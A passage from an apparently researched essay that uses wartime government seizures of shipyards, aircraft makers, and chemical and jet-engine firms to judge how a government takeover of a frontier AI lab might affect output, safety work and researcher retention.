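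Winkler credits these improvements with keeping the union at work even though it had not won its main demand. Productivity in the last three months of 1941 was between 22 and 39 percent higher than in the second quarter, when the company was under private management. This account may slightly overstate Bowen's success, because Winkler relies heavily on his memoir and the best month was December, when the attack on Pearl Harbor gave everyone a new reason to work hard. Winkler gives no accident figures, so it is unclear how many injuries the safety measures prevented.

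Bowen also wanted to run the yard well so that he could return it in good condition and give U.S. Steel no grounds to sue. Officials who expected to return a lab and face a claim for damages would have a similar reason not to drive away its researchers.

It helped that Bowen was an engineer who had worked in Navy shipyards and was running the Naval Research Laboratory at the same time. The Navy could send someone who understood the work because it had its own shipyards. The government has no frontier AI lab, so it would probably have to recruit someone with comparable expertise from one of the AI companies.

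### When the disputed practice changed

The government seized Federal Shipbuilding and S. A. Woods after each company rejected the same kind of membership rule. The Navy did not enforce the rule at Federal Shipbuilding, but the Army enforced it at S. A. Woods a year later. The difference was partly due to the men in charge. Patterson thought nobody should be able to defy the War Labor Board with impunity, while Knox was happy to let the matter drop. The country had also gone to war between the two seizures, and the government now had to protect an arrangement in which unions had promised not to strike and the board settled disputes instead.

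The wording of the orders differed too. In the order for S. A. Woods, Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to carry out the purposes of the board's ruling, an instruction he had not given the Navy. A president who seized a lab and wanted it to continue its alignment work would be wise to say so in the order, because otherwise the official sent to run the lab would decide.

The pattern is also weaker for the many seizures that began with a strike by workers who had defied the War Labor Board. In those cases the government overrode the strike and usually left the dispute for someone else to settle. At the Salem tanneries, for instance, a breakaway union had walked out, and the board's temporary instructions merely barred that union from recruiting or collecting dues on the premises.

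The government may also have changed other practices more often than the Army's history suggests. Admiral Bowen's safety program is known largely from his memoirs, and other officers may have made similar changes that nobody recorded.

Still, the record suggests that a complete overhaul of a seized lab is unlikely, at least at first. Officials would probably keep most of the managers and concentrate on the practice that prompted the seizure. This is only partly reassuring, because an order to remove refusals trained into a model, like those in Hallard's scenario, would directly affect the alignment team's work. The Army could change the union rule at S. A. Woods without changing how anyone made shells, but such refusals are much harder to separate from the rest of a model.

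The government also had allies inside the firms whose owners had defied it. The workers at S. A. Woods and Montgomery Ward wanted the terms the Army had come to impose, and the pickets at Kearny waved flags when Bowen drove in. At a lab seized over its safety rules, many researchers would probably agree with management, and officials would need those researchers to make the changes the government wanted.

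## Whether output and quality held up

Hallard predicts that researchers who resented a takeover would obey every order and still do worse work. Supporters of public operation expect a takeover to improve a firm that bad managers were holding back. Three aircraft companies allow a rough test of both predictions, because the government intervened differently at each. It ended a strike at North American Aviation and kept the managers. It forced out the president of Air Associates. It seized Brewster Aeronautical for failing to deliver airplanes, and the Navy gave the company two new boards of directors over the next thirteen months.

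### North American Aviation

In 1941 North American's plant in Inglewood, near Los Angeles, made about a fifth of the country's military planes. The United Automobile Workers had won the right to represent its workers that March by only 70 votes, according to LA Daily Mirror's *North American Aviation Strike* (2011). The workers struck for higher wages on June 5. The next day Roosevelt threatened to seize the plant, and he seized it on June 9.

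Most of the strikers came back within days. A June 11 press caption describes 7,000 day-shift workers back on the job while troops kept pickets away (Calisphere, 1941). Plant officials said on June 12 that production was normal again, according to the online article *FDR Forced to Send in Military During 1941 North American Aviation Strike*. On July 1 the workers approved a contract with the raises they had demanded, and the Army left soon afterward.

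The officials reported normal production without giving a count of planes, but their report is easy to believe because the same people had gone back to the same machines under the same managers. The seizure did no obvious lasting damage either. According to a history of the Army Air Forces on ibiblio, an online archive, Inglewood needed 14,800 hours of labor for each B-25 bomber airframe in January 1943, the same as Lockheed needed for the smaller P-38 fighter. A year later, Inglewood needed 10,700.

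At North American, the Army only had to get willing workers back to their jobs. A frontier lab's staff would probably already be working when the government arrived, so a takeover could not produce this kind of quick recovery.

### Air Associates

Air Associates employed between 600 and 800 people at its main plant in Bendix, New Jersey. Accounts differ on how badly the plant was doing when the Army arrived at the end of October 1941. The Army historians Fairchild and Grossman write that a series of strikes was delaying deliveries. Baird (1992), in *A Tale of Infamy*, says the company had replaced its strikers and reached record output, in which case the Army had little to restore. Baird opposes compulsory unionism and relies partly on papers from the widow of F. Leroy Hill, the company's president. But Fairchild and Grossman agree that the dispute was partly about Hill's refusal to accept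 government rulings.

The Army ordered Hill off the premises, and production soon returned to normal. The War Department then pressed the directors to replace him. Under Secretary Patterson said the company would go back to private control once it had managers who would "not have labor problems". In late November the directors elected Frederic Coburn, the chairman of a store chain. According to Time, the government had not previously removed a private management over a labor dispute during the defense program. Baird reports that 502 of the company's 800 employees signed a petition asking for Hill's return.

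The Army left on December 29, three days after Coburn signed a union contract. Within three months the company had fallen behind again. Fairchild and Grossman write that it improved only when the old management regained control in April 1942.

Air Associates is the best evidence among the three cases that replacing managers can damage a working firm. The War Department had wanted a president who could get along with the union, but that ability did not make him good at producing aircraft parts. An official who chose a lab's research director for her willingness to remove a model's refusals would run the same risk. The damage became apparent only after the Army had left, so anyone assessing the seizure on the day of the hand-back would have called it a success.

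Still, the only evidence for the relapse is one sentence without figures. Demand for aircraft parts rose sharply after Pearl Harbor, so the company could have fallen behind its orders while making as much as before. It's also unclear who came back in April. Baird writes that Hill moved to Illinois in 1942 and founded two other companies there, so the returning managers may have been his former colleagues.

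### Brewster under new managers

Brewster made carriages and car bodies before it began building aircraft in the 1930s. It grew from 40 employees in 1932 to 20,000 in 1943, according to a history of the Naval Air Development Center, which later occupied the company's plant in Johnsville, Pennsylvania. Brewster had promised the first of its new dive bombers, the Buccaneer, for mid-February 1942. By April it had not delivered one, and Roosevelt told the Navy to take over the company.

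Explanations for the failure differed. Senator Harry Byrd said one plant was running at 40 percent of capacity because of labor slowdowns. Company officials blamed late parts from subcontractors and the Navy's many design changes. The *Philadelphia Record* reported that three men who controlled Brewster's export sales had siphoned off $5.5 million through shadow companies. Firing the managers would have dealt with the last problem but not necessarily the others.

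The Navy took possession of Brewster on April 18, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and put George Westervelt in charge. He was a retired captain who had once run the Naval Aircraft Factory. A month later the Navy returned the company to private management under a board it had chosen, headed by the aircraft engineer C. A. Van Dusen. So only the first month is evidence about government operation, and the next two years are evidence about managers picked by the government. The Navy still kept a strong hold on the company. In early 1943 a panel headed by Van Dusen took control of the 27 percent of the shares owned by the former chairman and the export agents.

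The new board did not solve the problem. The War Labor Board reported a slowdown in late 1942, and Time called Brewster one of the most substantial American "production fizzles" of the war. In May 1943 the company got another board under Henry Kaiser, who was famous for building ships quickly. By then Brewster was starting to make the Corsair, a successful Navy fighter designed by another company, Vought.

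Kaiser's first months were no better. Brewster delivered two Corsairs in May, two in June, two in July and none in August, according to aviation historian Phil Listemann's *Le mystère du Brewster F3A-1 BuNo 11289*. A dispute over plant guards caused a four-day strike in late August. In September Senator Harry Truman investigated and found conditions "extremely bad". At one point 24 engines sat unused for a month because the plant had no bolts to mount them. That October, eighteen months after the seizure, a House subcommittee opened hearings on why the company had failed to produce (House Naval Affairs Committee, *Brewster Aeronautical Corporation*, 1944).

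Production finally rose that autumn. Brewster had delivered 136 Corsairs by the end of 1943, and it delivered another 599 between January and early July 1944. The Navy accepted about 120 in May 1944, Brewster's best month.

### How much credit Kaiser deserves

In early 1944 the local *Doylestown Intelligencer* reported that Kaiser had raised production by 350 percent, reduced the labor in each plane from 32,000 hours to 13,000, and cut the payroll by a third. The NADC history repeats these figures but doesn't give the period they cover. The 350 percent can't be the increase in Corsair deliveries since Kaiser arrived, because those rose far more, from two a month to more than a hundred. The figure may include the older Buccaneers or be measured from a later month.

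The fall in labor hours is impressive, but other manufacturers improved too. Aircraft workers get faster as they repeat a job, and managers find better ways to organize it. Across the industry, the weight of airframes accepted per employee rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944). The table compares Kaiser's result with the figures on ibiblio for other factories, which run from January 1943 to January 1944.

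| Plane and manufacturer | Hours at start | Hours at end | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corsair, Brewster under Kaiser | 32,000 | 13,000 | 59% |
| P-47, Republic | 22,200 | 9,100 | 59% |
| C-46, Curtiss | 113,000 | 49,500 | 56% |
| C-54, Douglas | 142,100 | 62,600 | 56% |
| B-17, Boeing | 35,400 | 18,600 | 47% |
| B-24, Consolidated Vultee | 24,800 | 14,500 | 42% |
| P-38, Lockheed | 14,800 | 9,600 | 35% |
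| B-25, North American | 14,800 | 10,700 | 28% |

Republic made the same proportional improvement in a year without Kaiser or a seizure. Brewster was also learning to build a new plane, and labor hours usually fall fastest at that stage. Kaiser probably helped, since Brewster had delivered so little before he came, but much of the gain would have come from building more Corsairs.

Two other companies were building Corsairs at the same time, which allows a closer comparison. Goodyear, a tire company that Listemann says knew nothing about building airplanes, flew its first Corsair two months before Brewster did. Vought's *Model Number*, a production table, lists 377 Goodyear planes for 1943 and 2,108 for 1944. Even in Brewster's best month, Goodyear delivered 220 and Vought 254, according to Vought's *F4U-1 Corsair*.

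Brewster's planes also took more labor to build. An aviation forum thread, *faa pilots impression of the corsair*, includes an unlabeled monthly table that appears to give labor hours per Corsair. For April 1944 it lists about 18,300 for Brewster, 10,000 for Goodyear and 8,100 for Vought. If the table does show labor hours, the newspaper's figure of 13,000 was too low for Brewster.

By 1944, Brewster had improved a lot but was still doing much worse than its competitors. Supporters of public operation can point to the recovery under a second set of Navy-backed managers. But the first set achieved little in a year, so removing bad managers was evidently not enough.

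### Why the Navy cancelled the contract

Kaiser left on May 15, 1944, saying that he had finished the emergency job. Time's *Again, Brewster* cast doubt on that, since the company had completed only a third of its Corsair contract and now faced its sixth change of management in two years. Four days after Kaiser left, the Navy cancelled the rest of its Corsair order, which was almost all of Brewster's business.

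Navy officials gave three reasons for closing Brewster's factory. They were cutting fighter purchases by $181 million, and Brewster had the smallest of the three Corsair contracts. The company had no other important war work. Its planes also cost more than those of its two competitors. But a union leader accused the Navy of misrepresenting Brewster's output and lying about its costs, according to Glotzer (1944), who wrote from the Trotskyist left. The union leader was trying to save his members' jobs, but the Navy also had an interest, because it needed to justify closing a combat aircraft factory in the middle of a war.

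Brewster dismissed 4,500 people at once. Thousands of others refused to leave the plants and pledged to work without pay, according to Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. During the two-day protest in Johnsville, they assembled eight planes in one day, a record for the plant and nearly twice its average daily rate that month. They may have been finishing planes that were almost complete. The workforce may also have been capable of much more than three managements had got out of it.

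### Whether Brewster's Corsairs were badly made

None of the Navy's three reasons was about quality, but Brewster's Corsairs have a reputation for being dangerous. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article on the Buccaneer, several Corsairs lost their wings because of poor fittings, and the Navy then limited the planes' speed, prohibited violent maneuvers and never sent them to front-line units. If that is right, Brewster had a serious quality problem even as its output recovered under Kaiser.

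The Corsair researcher Dana Bell, quoted in the forum thread, says Navy records do not support the claim that Brewster's planes were inferior. The same subcontractors built the wings for Brewster, Vought and Goodyear, and all three manufacturers had trouble with failing hinges. Bell says Brewster's planes went to training units because they were older versions. Brewster was so far behind that it was still delivering them after Vought and Goodyear had moved on to newer ones. He adds that the Navy wrote a long report defending its decision to close the factory, and that the report would have been the obvious place to mention bad workmanship.

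Listemann separately reaches the same conclusion. Britain took 430 of Brewster's Corsairs, and he argues it would have complained or sent them back if they had been defective. Of the roughly 305 that stayed in the United States, more than a hundred had accidents, about twenty of them fatal. Listemann considers this normal for aircraft used in training, though he doesn't give figures for other types.

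Bell and Listemann have the better case. The Naval Institute article cites no document for the wing failures, and even if they happened, the cause may have been a part that Vought and Goodyear also used. The Navy's report doesn't mention the failures, but this is weaker evidence than Bell suggests. The Navy had chosen Brewster's directors and accepted its planes, so admitting that the wings came off would have embarrassed the Navy too. Lawsuits followed the cancellation, and Bell says that government lawyers removed most of the Brewster files, leaving little in the archives.

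The Buccaneer is a clearer example of output without value. Brewster built 771 of these bombers, counting the British version, nearly all after the seizure. The company had recovered by the measure that prompted Roosevelt to act, which was whether any bombers were arriving, but as far as the Naval Institute can tell, none of them ever flew in combat.

Companies under private control also shipped bad goods. The Cincinnati Enquirer reported that a court-martial convicted three Army Air Forces officers of neglecting the inspection of engines at a privately run Wright Aeronautical plant in Ohio. Those officers worked for the customer and had no part in running the factory. But if one department both ran a lab and decided whether the lab's models were safe enough to use, its officials would be judging their own work.

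### Which firms the government seized

Brewster's history illustrates a problem with all of this evidence. The government seized firms when they were on strike, defying a ruling or failing to deliver, so almost every seized firm was doing unusually badly at the time. This selection problem can mislead in both directions.

A firm at its worst will often improve whatever anyone does, as strikes end, missing parts arrive and workers learn the job. If the government steps in at the low point, it will seem to have caused the recovery. Some improvement at Brewster was likely anyway, so an improvement there is weaker evidence against Hallard's view than it first appears. It is just as easy to blame a seizure for a failure that was already coming.

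The usual remedy is to compare the seized firms with similar ones that the government left alone. Nobody did this at the time, and it would be hard to do now. When the Navy took Brewster, Time reported that it was the fifth firm seized since the war began in Europe and that the other four had all been in labor disputes. No comparable aircraft company that stayed in private hands was failing as badly. Goodyear's work on the same design shows what a competent manufacturer could do, but not what Brewster would have done under its old managers.

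This is less of a problem for Federal Shipbuilding, because Winkler measured the Navy's gains there against a normal quarter before the strike. The gains were therefore more than a recovery from the stoppage.

For a frontier lab the bias would run the other way. A president would want to control a lab because its models were among the best in the world, so he would probably seize it near its peak. Labs often trade places at the top, so one that was leading when it was seized might well have slipped within a year anyway. Hallard's supporters would then blame the government for a decline it had not caused. Officials would also lack the easy early gains they could get by restarting a plant on strike.

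### The Army historians' verdict

Fairchild and Grossman call seizure "an unqualified success" as a way of keeping up production. Their evidence supports this if the alternative was a strike. Workers returned at North American, Air Associates and most of the benches in the Salem tanneries, and goods began to leave the plants.

The War Department's way of measuring the harm from strikes favored this conclusion. It counted the planes or shells that the idle workers could have made, a measure that civilian agencies disputed. By that measure, a seizure succeeds as soon as people are back at work, regardless of what they produce six months later. Similarly, the sixty-day rule in Roosevelt's orders did not depend on whether the goods were as well made as before.

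The verdict also leaves out Brewster, the hardest case, because Fairchild and Grossman were writing about the Army and the Navy seized Brewster. Some of the Army's seizures, such as S. A. Woods and the tanneries, are weak evidence about production because the Army was there mainly to enforce labor rulings. Air Associates relapsed after the Army left, so it did not count against the Army's record either.

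As the historians say, the government could restart a seized plant quickly and keep it running for as long as it was in control. But they do not show that seized firms kept improving as fast as their competitors, which a frontier lab would have to do.

### How soon a lab's decline would show

Even in a factory it was hard to tell when people had stopped trying. Fairchild and Grossman note that workers could hide a slowdown behind all sorts of arguments, and usually the only solid evidence was falling output, which managers could at least see. When a regional board refused a raise at an aircraft plant in Des Moines, production dropped by more than a third, and it recovered once the workers got their money. In a spring 1942 survey, 17 percent of workers in the Detroit area admitted to slowing down.

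The Des Moines managers knew what a normal week looked like, but a frontier lab has no such baseline because nobody knows in advance how good the next model ought to be. Scores on standard tests, the most visible measure, would be late and misleading. The first models released after a takeover would depend largely on research done before it, so the lab could appear to be doing well for months while its researchers were losing interest. Scores would probably keep rising even if the lab was getting worse, just as Brewster's labor hours fell while it remained the most expensive of the three Corsair manufacturers.

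Officials would get an earlier warning from inside the lab by tracking how much computing power it needs to reach a given level of performance, the nearest equivalent of labor hours per plane. Researchers commonly use small training runs to predict how a large one will turn out. If large runs repeatedly fell short of these predictions, officials could spot a problem well before a release. This works only if the predictions are honest. They would come from the same people whose effort was in question, who could quietly set easier targets.

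A decline in safety work would take longer to notice. If the lab's testers reported fewer problems, the models might have become safer or the testers might have stopped looking so hard. The failures they missed could stay hidden until someone used the model in a demanding situation, as a weak wing fitting does until a pilot pulls out of a dive. Planting known faults in test models and counting how many the safety team catches could reveal a decline sooner. Officials would need earlier results for comparison, so the lab would have to start these tests before the takeover.

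Rivals would be the other source of comparison. The Navy could see how badly Brewster was doing because Vought and Goodyear were building the same airplane at the same time, with fewer hours of labor and far more deliveries. If the government took over one American lab, officials could compare its models with other labs' and might recognize a serious decline within a year or so. If it merged all the labs into one project, as Aschenbrenner proposed, officials would have only foreign models for comparison. If the project then fell well short of what separate labs would have achieved, that might be impossible to prove.

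## Whether technical staff stayed

In Hallard's scenario, a lab begins to decline when three or four important people resign within a month. It is hard to tell whether anything similar happened at seized plants, because officials counted production workers. Fairchild and Grossman report that 82 percent of the workforce turned up when the Salem tanneries reopened under the Army, but their chapter on seizures gives no such figure for engineers. An engineer who left an aircraft plant would not have stopped the assembly line that week, so the officers in charge had little reason to record the departure.

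Evidence about engineers is therefore indirect. The wartime rules on changing jobs show how free engineers were to leave, and the histories of a few research companies show how firms that depended on technical staff fared under government control.

### The freedom to quit

The War Labor Disputes Act punished people who organized strikes at seized plants but left individuals free to quit. It shielded individuals from punishment "by reason only" of having stopped work. An engineer could therefore safely resign from a seized aircraft plant, but he might have broken the law if he urged the rest of the design office to walk out with him.

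A federal court confirmed the first half of this in *France Packing Co. v. Dailey* (1946), saying that the act did not prevent an employee of a seized plant "from leaving his job for any reason". This was an aside, since the case concerned a different section of the act, on privately run plants. On appeal in 1948, the judges saw "a wide distinction" between a worker who quits and a group that stops production to get its way.

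Current labor law draws a similar line. Under 29 U.S.C. § 143, nothing in the chapter on labor relations makes it illegal for an individual to quit, and no court may use the chapter to force anyone to work. Employees who quit together in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" are not considered to be on strike. That clause covers only dangers at the employee's own place of work, so an alignment researcher who quit because she thought a model might harm the public would have trouble relying on it.

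### Draft deferments and permission to leave

For men of military age, the draft was a stronger reason to stay in their jobs. Local draft boards deferred men whose work mattered to the war, and a man who stopped doing that work could lose his deferment. In June 1941, during the strike at North American Aviation, Selective Service director Lewis Hershey told the boards to cancel the deferments of strikers who held up defense production. After a 1944 transit strike in Philadelphia, the Army referred four of the strike's leaders to Selective Service, which ordered two of them to report for induction.

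The government had more trouble with people who left one at a time. In January 1943 it told draft boards to give more weight to a man's job than to his family. Fathers aged 18 to 37 would lose their deferments if they worked in occupations on a "nondeferrable" list. The instruction was so unpopular that local boards refused to follow it, and in December Congress passed a law that made fathers the last to be drafted, whatever their jobs. Selective Service then withdrew the instruction.

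The War Manpower Commission, which was supposed to direct workers to where the country needed them, tried to control hiring instead. In the first half of 1944, it extended employment ceilings to most of the country, along with a requirement that employers hire through the U.S. Employment Service. But it had few ways to punish employers who ignored these rules.

These controls kept some people in their jobs. Two hundred mechanics at Brewster, a badly run aircraft company, petitioned for release so that they could look for work elsewhere, but did not get it, according to the NADC history. The petition came to light in September 1943, more than a year after the Navy had returned Brewster to private management, so the seizure probably wasn't what kept them there. Still, if Brewster's engineers also wanted to leave, low turnover among them would not mean that they were content.

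The toughest measure was the "work-or-fight" order issued in December 1944 by James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion. It called for drafting men under 38 who left essential jobs without their draft board's permission or had never held such a job. The Army took more than 12,000 men this way, though few were fit to serve. The plan was to send them back into war industry as reservists, but Fairchild and Grossman write that none went, because the War Department opposed it. They also cite another writer who thought most of the men did go back.

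Anna Rosenberg, the Manpower Commission's regional director in New York, told Byrnes that the order was "unquestionably halting the exodus of many workers". But in January and February 1945, about 400,000 people took the most urgent war jobs, while at least 300,000 others left such jobs to look for work that would last into peacetime. Fairchild and Grossman conclude that the program seems to have accomplished very little.

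The controls therefore kept some workers in jobs they wanted to leave, but didn't stop many others from leaving once people expected the war to end. This limits what we can learn from an engineer's decision to stay at a seized plant in 1943. He may have stayed because he supported the war, feared the draft or failed to get a release, and none of those reasons would apply to an AI researcher in peacetime.

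### The failed labor draft

Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Under Secretary Patterson wanted a national service law, under which the government could assign civilians to war jobs. Senator Warren Austin and Representative James Wadsworth introduced a bill for one in February 1943. It covered men from 18 to 65 and women from 18 to 50. The government would call for volunteers first. If too few came forward, it would assign people to a plant at the same pay and hours as the plant's other employees.

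Supporters of the bill argued that civilians owed the war effort as much as soldiers did, and that Britain already had such a law. The two main union federations and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed it. Opponents said that making a person work for a private company's profit was involuntary servitude. The manufacturers predicted that output would fall because compulsion could not replace "the initiative and willing effort of free men". Hallard makes a similar argument about AI researchers, but the manufacturers were talking about ordinary industrial workers. J. Douglas Brown, an adviser in the War Department, also suspected that compulsion might lose more production than it gained.

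Roosevelt was lukewarm about a national service bill, and it died in committee. He endorsed national service in January 1944, but a revised bill stalled as the military news improved. He tried again after the German offensive in the Ardennes that December. The House voted 246 to 165 for a narrower bill, which would have required men aged 18 to 45 to stay in war jobs or move to them.

The War Department said the armed forces and industry needed another 1.6 million people. Union officials checked its list of short-staffed plants and found that a Curtiss-Wright plant that supposedly needed 2,600 workers was preparing to close for nine days. Bell Aircraft supposedly needed 1,600, but it laid off 500 on the day the unions checked. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics pointed out that the War Department had counted the demand for workers without subtracting the supply, and put the real shortage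 at about 200,000. The Senate passed a much weaker substitute bill and then, with Germany close to defeat, rejected a compromise by 46 votes to 29.

Congress would not conscript workers even during the Second World War, so it is unlikely to conscript AI researchers in peacetime. A law aimed at a few hundred specialists would upset far fewer voters than the Austin-Wadsworth bill did, so it might be easier to pass. But it would also be less useful, because a research director may never learn that a conscripted researcher has kept her best idea to herself, whereas a foreman can see whether a conscripted riveter is working.

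### Whether staff at a seized firm work for the government

A seizure can also make it unclear who employs the staff. The Supreme Court considered this in *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), after the government had seized most of the country's soft-coal mines. In November 1946 the union's president, John L. Lewis, declared his agreement with the Interior Department over. A federal judge ordered him and the union not to encourage a strike, but the miners walked out anyway. The judge fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million.

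Lewis relied on the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which bars federal courts from issuing most injunctions in labor disputes. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the Court, held that the act did not protect a strike against the government as employer, and that the miners counted as government employees for this purpose.

He reasoned that Congress had meant a seized mine to become a government facility "for purposes of production and operation", as if the government owned it outright. He also noted that Interior had negotiated wages, a safety code and a welfare fund with the union, in an agreement the mine owners had no part in, and that Lewis himself had described the miners as men "who now serve the Government of the United States". The companies' managers still ran the mines, but the government could remove them at any time.

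In the ruling, Vinson declined to decide whether the miners were federal employees "for every purpose which might be conceived". He also left open whether Interior's rules validly made the companies, rather than the government, responsible for the mines' profits, debts and taxes.

The ruling would help the government fight collective action at a seized lab. Even if the executives stayed in charge, officials could argue that the government had become the staff's employer and ask a judge to forbid anyone from organizing a walkout. A letter like the one OpenAI's employees signed in 2023, threatening to leave unless the board resigned, would be an obvious target. The government's case would be somewhat weaker than in 1947, because Vinson relied partly on the War Labor Disputes Act, which has expired. And an injunction against organizers would not stop researchers from accepting jobs elsewhere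 one by one.

The answer to the question he left open could cost a lab's staff a lot of money. Federal employees face pay limits, and conflict-of-interest rules can stop them from working on matters that affect companies whose shares they own. A researcher with most of her wealth in AI stock might leave just because she didn't know whether those rules applied to her.

### General Aniline & Film

The best American case of a research company under long government control is General Aniline & Film, which made dyes, photographic film and copying equipment. It was the second-largest photographic manufacturer in the United States after Eastman Kodak and the largest producer of khaki dye, according to Time's *Who Owns Aniline?* Patents and expertise from I.G. Farben, the German chemical combine, had helped it grow. On paper, a Swiss company owned most of its stock.

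The Treasury Department thought the Swiss company was a front for Farben. In January 1942, after 50 of its agents had spent a month inside General Aniline, the department fired five senior executives without warning. All were naturalized Americans born in Germany, and four had once worked for Farben. They included the managers of the film and copying divisions. The Treasury froze their money and banned them from the premises and from communicating with their former employees, as Time's *Strange Doings at Aniline* reported.

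The company protested that this would hamper war work. The Treasury replied that production was fairly standardized and that "second-string men" could keep it going. Time added that the department would rather wreck the company than take more chances. The department feared that some employees had access to military secrets. Three German citizens at the film plant had developed movies of secret tank tests, and many of the technicians who installed and serviced copying machines in defense plants were German-born. Time did not report any sabotage.

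The government seized well over 90 percent of General Aniline's stock on February 16, 1942, according to the American filing in the International Court of Justice's *Interhandel Case*. Time's *Clean Slate at Aniline* reported that by spring the last of the old directors had gone and the Treasury had picked a new board of four. The government treated General Aniline more harshly than most seized companies. The Alien Property Custodian generally kept managers he trusted and replaced them only where he thought enemy influence had reached the management.

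So the recorded departures at General Aniline were dismissals. It is less clear what happened to the chemists who worked under those executives. Research continued in some form. The Science History Institute's *General Aniline and Film Corporation Central Research Laboratory* file, on chemists at the company's central laboratory in Easton, Pennsylvania, includes material from 1943. The institute also holds a company brochure covering the years to 1946, which has a section on research and advertises Ansco Color film and paper. But neither item shows how many of the chemists had been there before the government took over.

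General Aniline's products are easier to trace than its staff. *I. G. Farben in America* (2006), a scholarly history of the company's technology, finds that General Aniline moved into new fields under government ownership, but did so using German innovations from before the war. Some of these came from Walter Reppe, a Farben chemist who had found ways to make new materials from acetylene under pressure. By 1958 General Aniline was one of the largest US producers of polyvinyl ethers, which are among those materials.

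In the late 1950s, *Time* described General Aniline as a "vast" chemical and camera-supply empire with assets of $163 million. The whole American chemical industry boomed after the war, so the company's size does not prove that the government managed it well. The government was also slow to fix obvious problems. Under Farben, General Aniline made dyes while a separate company, General Dyestuff, sold them and set the production schedules. The Justice Department did not merge the two until 1953, eleven years after taking control of both, according to the Science History Institute's *General Dyestuff Corporation collection*.

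General Aniline was the largest of 434 enemy companies that the government took over, and the one it kept longest, Time reported. The government sold it in 1965, after settling with the Swiss. The company stopped making film in 1977, according to Binghamton University, and stopped making dyes in the same decade. Other American dye makers were closing too, so it would be unfair to blame 23 years of government control for all of this.

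The Treasury was right that the company could keep working without its top executives. Hallard would answer, also correctly, that it lived off ideas it had inherited. But Farben had controlled the company's research before the war, so its reliance on German ideas predated the government's purge. Officials who thought AI agents could now do the work of the people they had fired would be repeating the Treasury's argument in a field where inherited knowledge goes out of date much faster. Reppe's chemistry was still good business fifteen years later, whereas an AI lab that stopped producing new ideas would fall behind within months.

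The Custodian's experience with patents also shows that written records can leave out important information. His office took over thousands of enemy patents and licensed many of them to American companies. In one case, the issued patents for making nitroglycerin from petroleum omitted a necessary step, which his staff happened to find in an abandoned application. If the inventors had never written the step down, nobody in Washington could have asked them about it during the war.

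### Schering

The government also seized Schering, a New Jersey drug company with a German parent. *Records of the Office of the Alien Property Custodian* lists 43,994 of its common shares among the property taken. Schering's later history gives more support to the view that research can survive a takeover.

In 1943 the Custodian made Francis Brown, a government lawyer whose career had not been in the drug industry, president of Schering. But the company's chemists later developed chlorpheniramine, an antihistamine still in use today, which Schering began selling as Chlor-Trimeton in the late 1940s. The government sold the company to a group of American investors in 1952, and Brown stayed on as president.

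Schering's discovery is evidence against the prediction, drawn from Thierer's argument, that firms under government control would keep making old products and develop few new ones. But the government objected to Schering's German owner, not to its chemists' research, and after removing that owner it wanted a healthy company to sell. A president who seized a lab over its models' refusals would be in dispute with the researchers about their research.

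### Power Jets

The British company Power Jets resembles a frontier lab more than any of the American firms do, although it was nationalized rather than seized. It was a small company built around one new technology, the jet engine, and its inventor, Frank Whittle. Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, had patented a jet engine in 1930. Power Jets was founded in 1936, ran its first engine a year later, and powered Britain's first jet flight in May 1941. By then it depended on government money, and larger companies were working from its designs.

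In 1943 Whittle himself suggested that the government nationalize the whole jet industry, because he thought the established engine makers would profit from technology that the public had paid for. Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, decided to take only Power Jets. The government bought it in 1944 for £135,500 and left its much bigger competitors in private hands.

The best-known departures came almost two years later. In 1946 the government merged Power Jets with a group of its own turbine researchers to form the National Gas Turbine Establishment. The merged body would do research and advise industry, but no longer design and build complete engines. Private manufacturers had not wanted a state-owned competitor. Whittle resigned from the board in January, and about sixteen of his engineers left too.

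Britain lost an experienced design team and its projects, including an early ducted-fan engine for long-range aircraft. Most airliners now use engines of this type. Britain's jet industry survived because Rolls-Royce and de Havilland already had successful engines. The damage would have been much worse if the government had put every jet engineer in the country into Power Jets before changing the company's purpose.

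The timing suggests that the engineers objected more to losing their work than to government ownership. They had wanted to build engines, but officials told them to study engines for others to build. A government might similarly let a lab's alignment team write reports on finished models but take away its say in how the lab trains them. The team's best people might then leave, even if it kept its budget and job titles.

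The end of the war probably contributed to the resignations as well. Until 1945 the engineers were working on a weapon their country urgently needed, and Britain restricted job changes in essential industries more tightly than the United States did. By 1946 the work was no longer urgent and Britain was lifting the restrictions. The resignations came after the first year of nationalization, so an assessment at that point would have missed them.

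### What could hold a lab's researchers

An American AI researcher today is much freer to leave than a wartime engineer was, unless she is a foreigner or does classified work.

| Restraint | Engineer at a seized plant in 1943 | Researcher at a seized American lab in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military draft | Could lose his deferment by leaving | None since 1973 |
| Permission to change jobs | Often needed for other war work | Not needed |
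| Organizing a walkout | A crime | Possibly illegal, if the staff count as federal employees |
| Secrecy | Covered military projects | Could cover most of the lab's methods |
| Foreign citizenship | Could rule out secret work | Could rule out secret work, and ties many visas to the employer |

Many foreign researchers hold H-1B visas, which are tied to a particular employer. They can move to another American company once it files a petition for them, and if they lose or quit their job, they usually have up to 60 days to find a new employer. A researcher whose employer is also sponsoring her for a green card may have to restart part of that process. These rules delay leaving more than they prevent it. But the government decides on the petitions, so a foreign researcher who wanted to leave a seized lab for another company would need approval from the government that had seized it.

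Secrecy rules could keep American citizens from leaving more effectively. A person who has worked with classified information is barred from using it in an uncleared job, however long ago she left. If the government seized a lab, it could argue that the lab's methods were now under its control and classify them. A researcher could still resign and join a rival, but she couldn't use anything classified she had learned about training models, which might leave her with little to offer.

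Classifying the lab's methods and having staff sign secrecy agreements would discourage later departures. But researchers who expected this would be better off leaving before they signed, so announcing a takeover might set off resignations. Officials could limit the resignations by classifying only a narrow set of methods and saying so on the first day.

Security clearances would also push out some people who supported the takeover and wanted to stay. With rare exceptions, only American citizens can hold a clearance, so if officials required one for a lab's main research, many of its foreign researchers would have to stop working on it. The Treasury did much the same at General Aniline, where it removed five executives because it judged that secret work was unsafe around people born in Germany. The company could do without them because it mostly made dye and film by known methods. A frontier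 lab recruits worldwide, and the people it had to remove might include those who best understood how its models could fail.

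## What government operation did for safety in the coal mines

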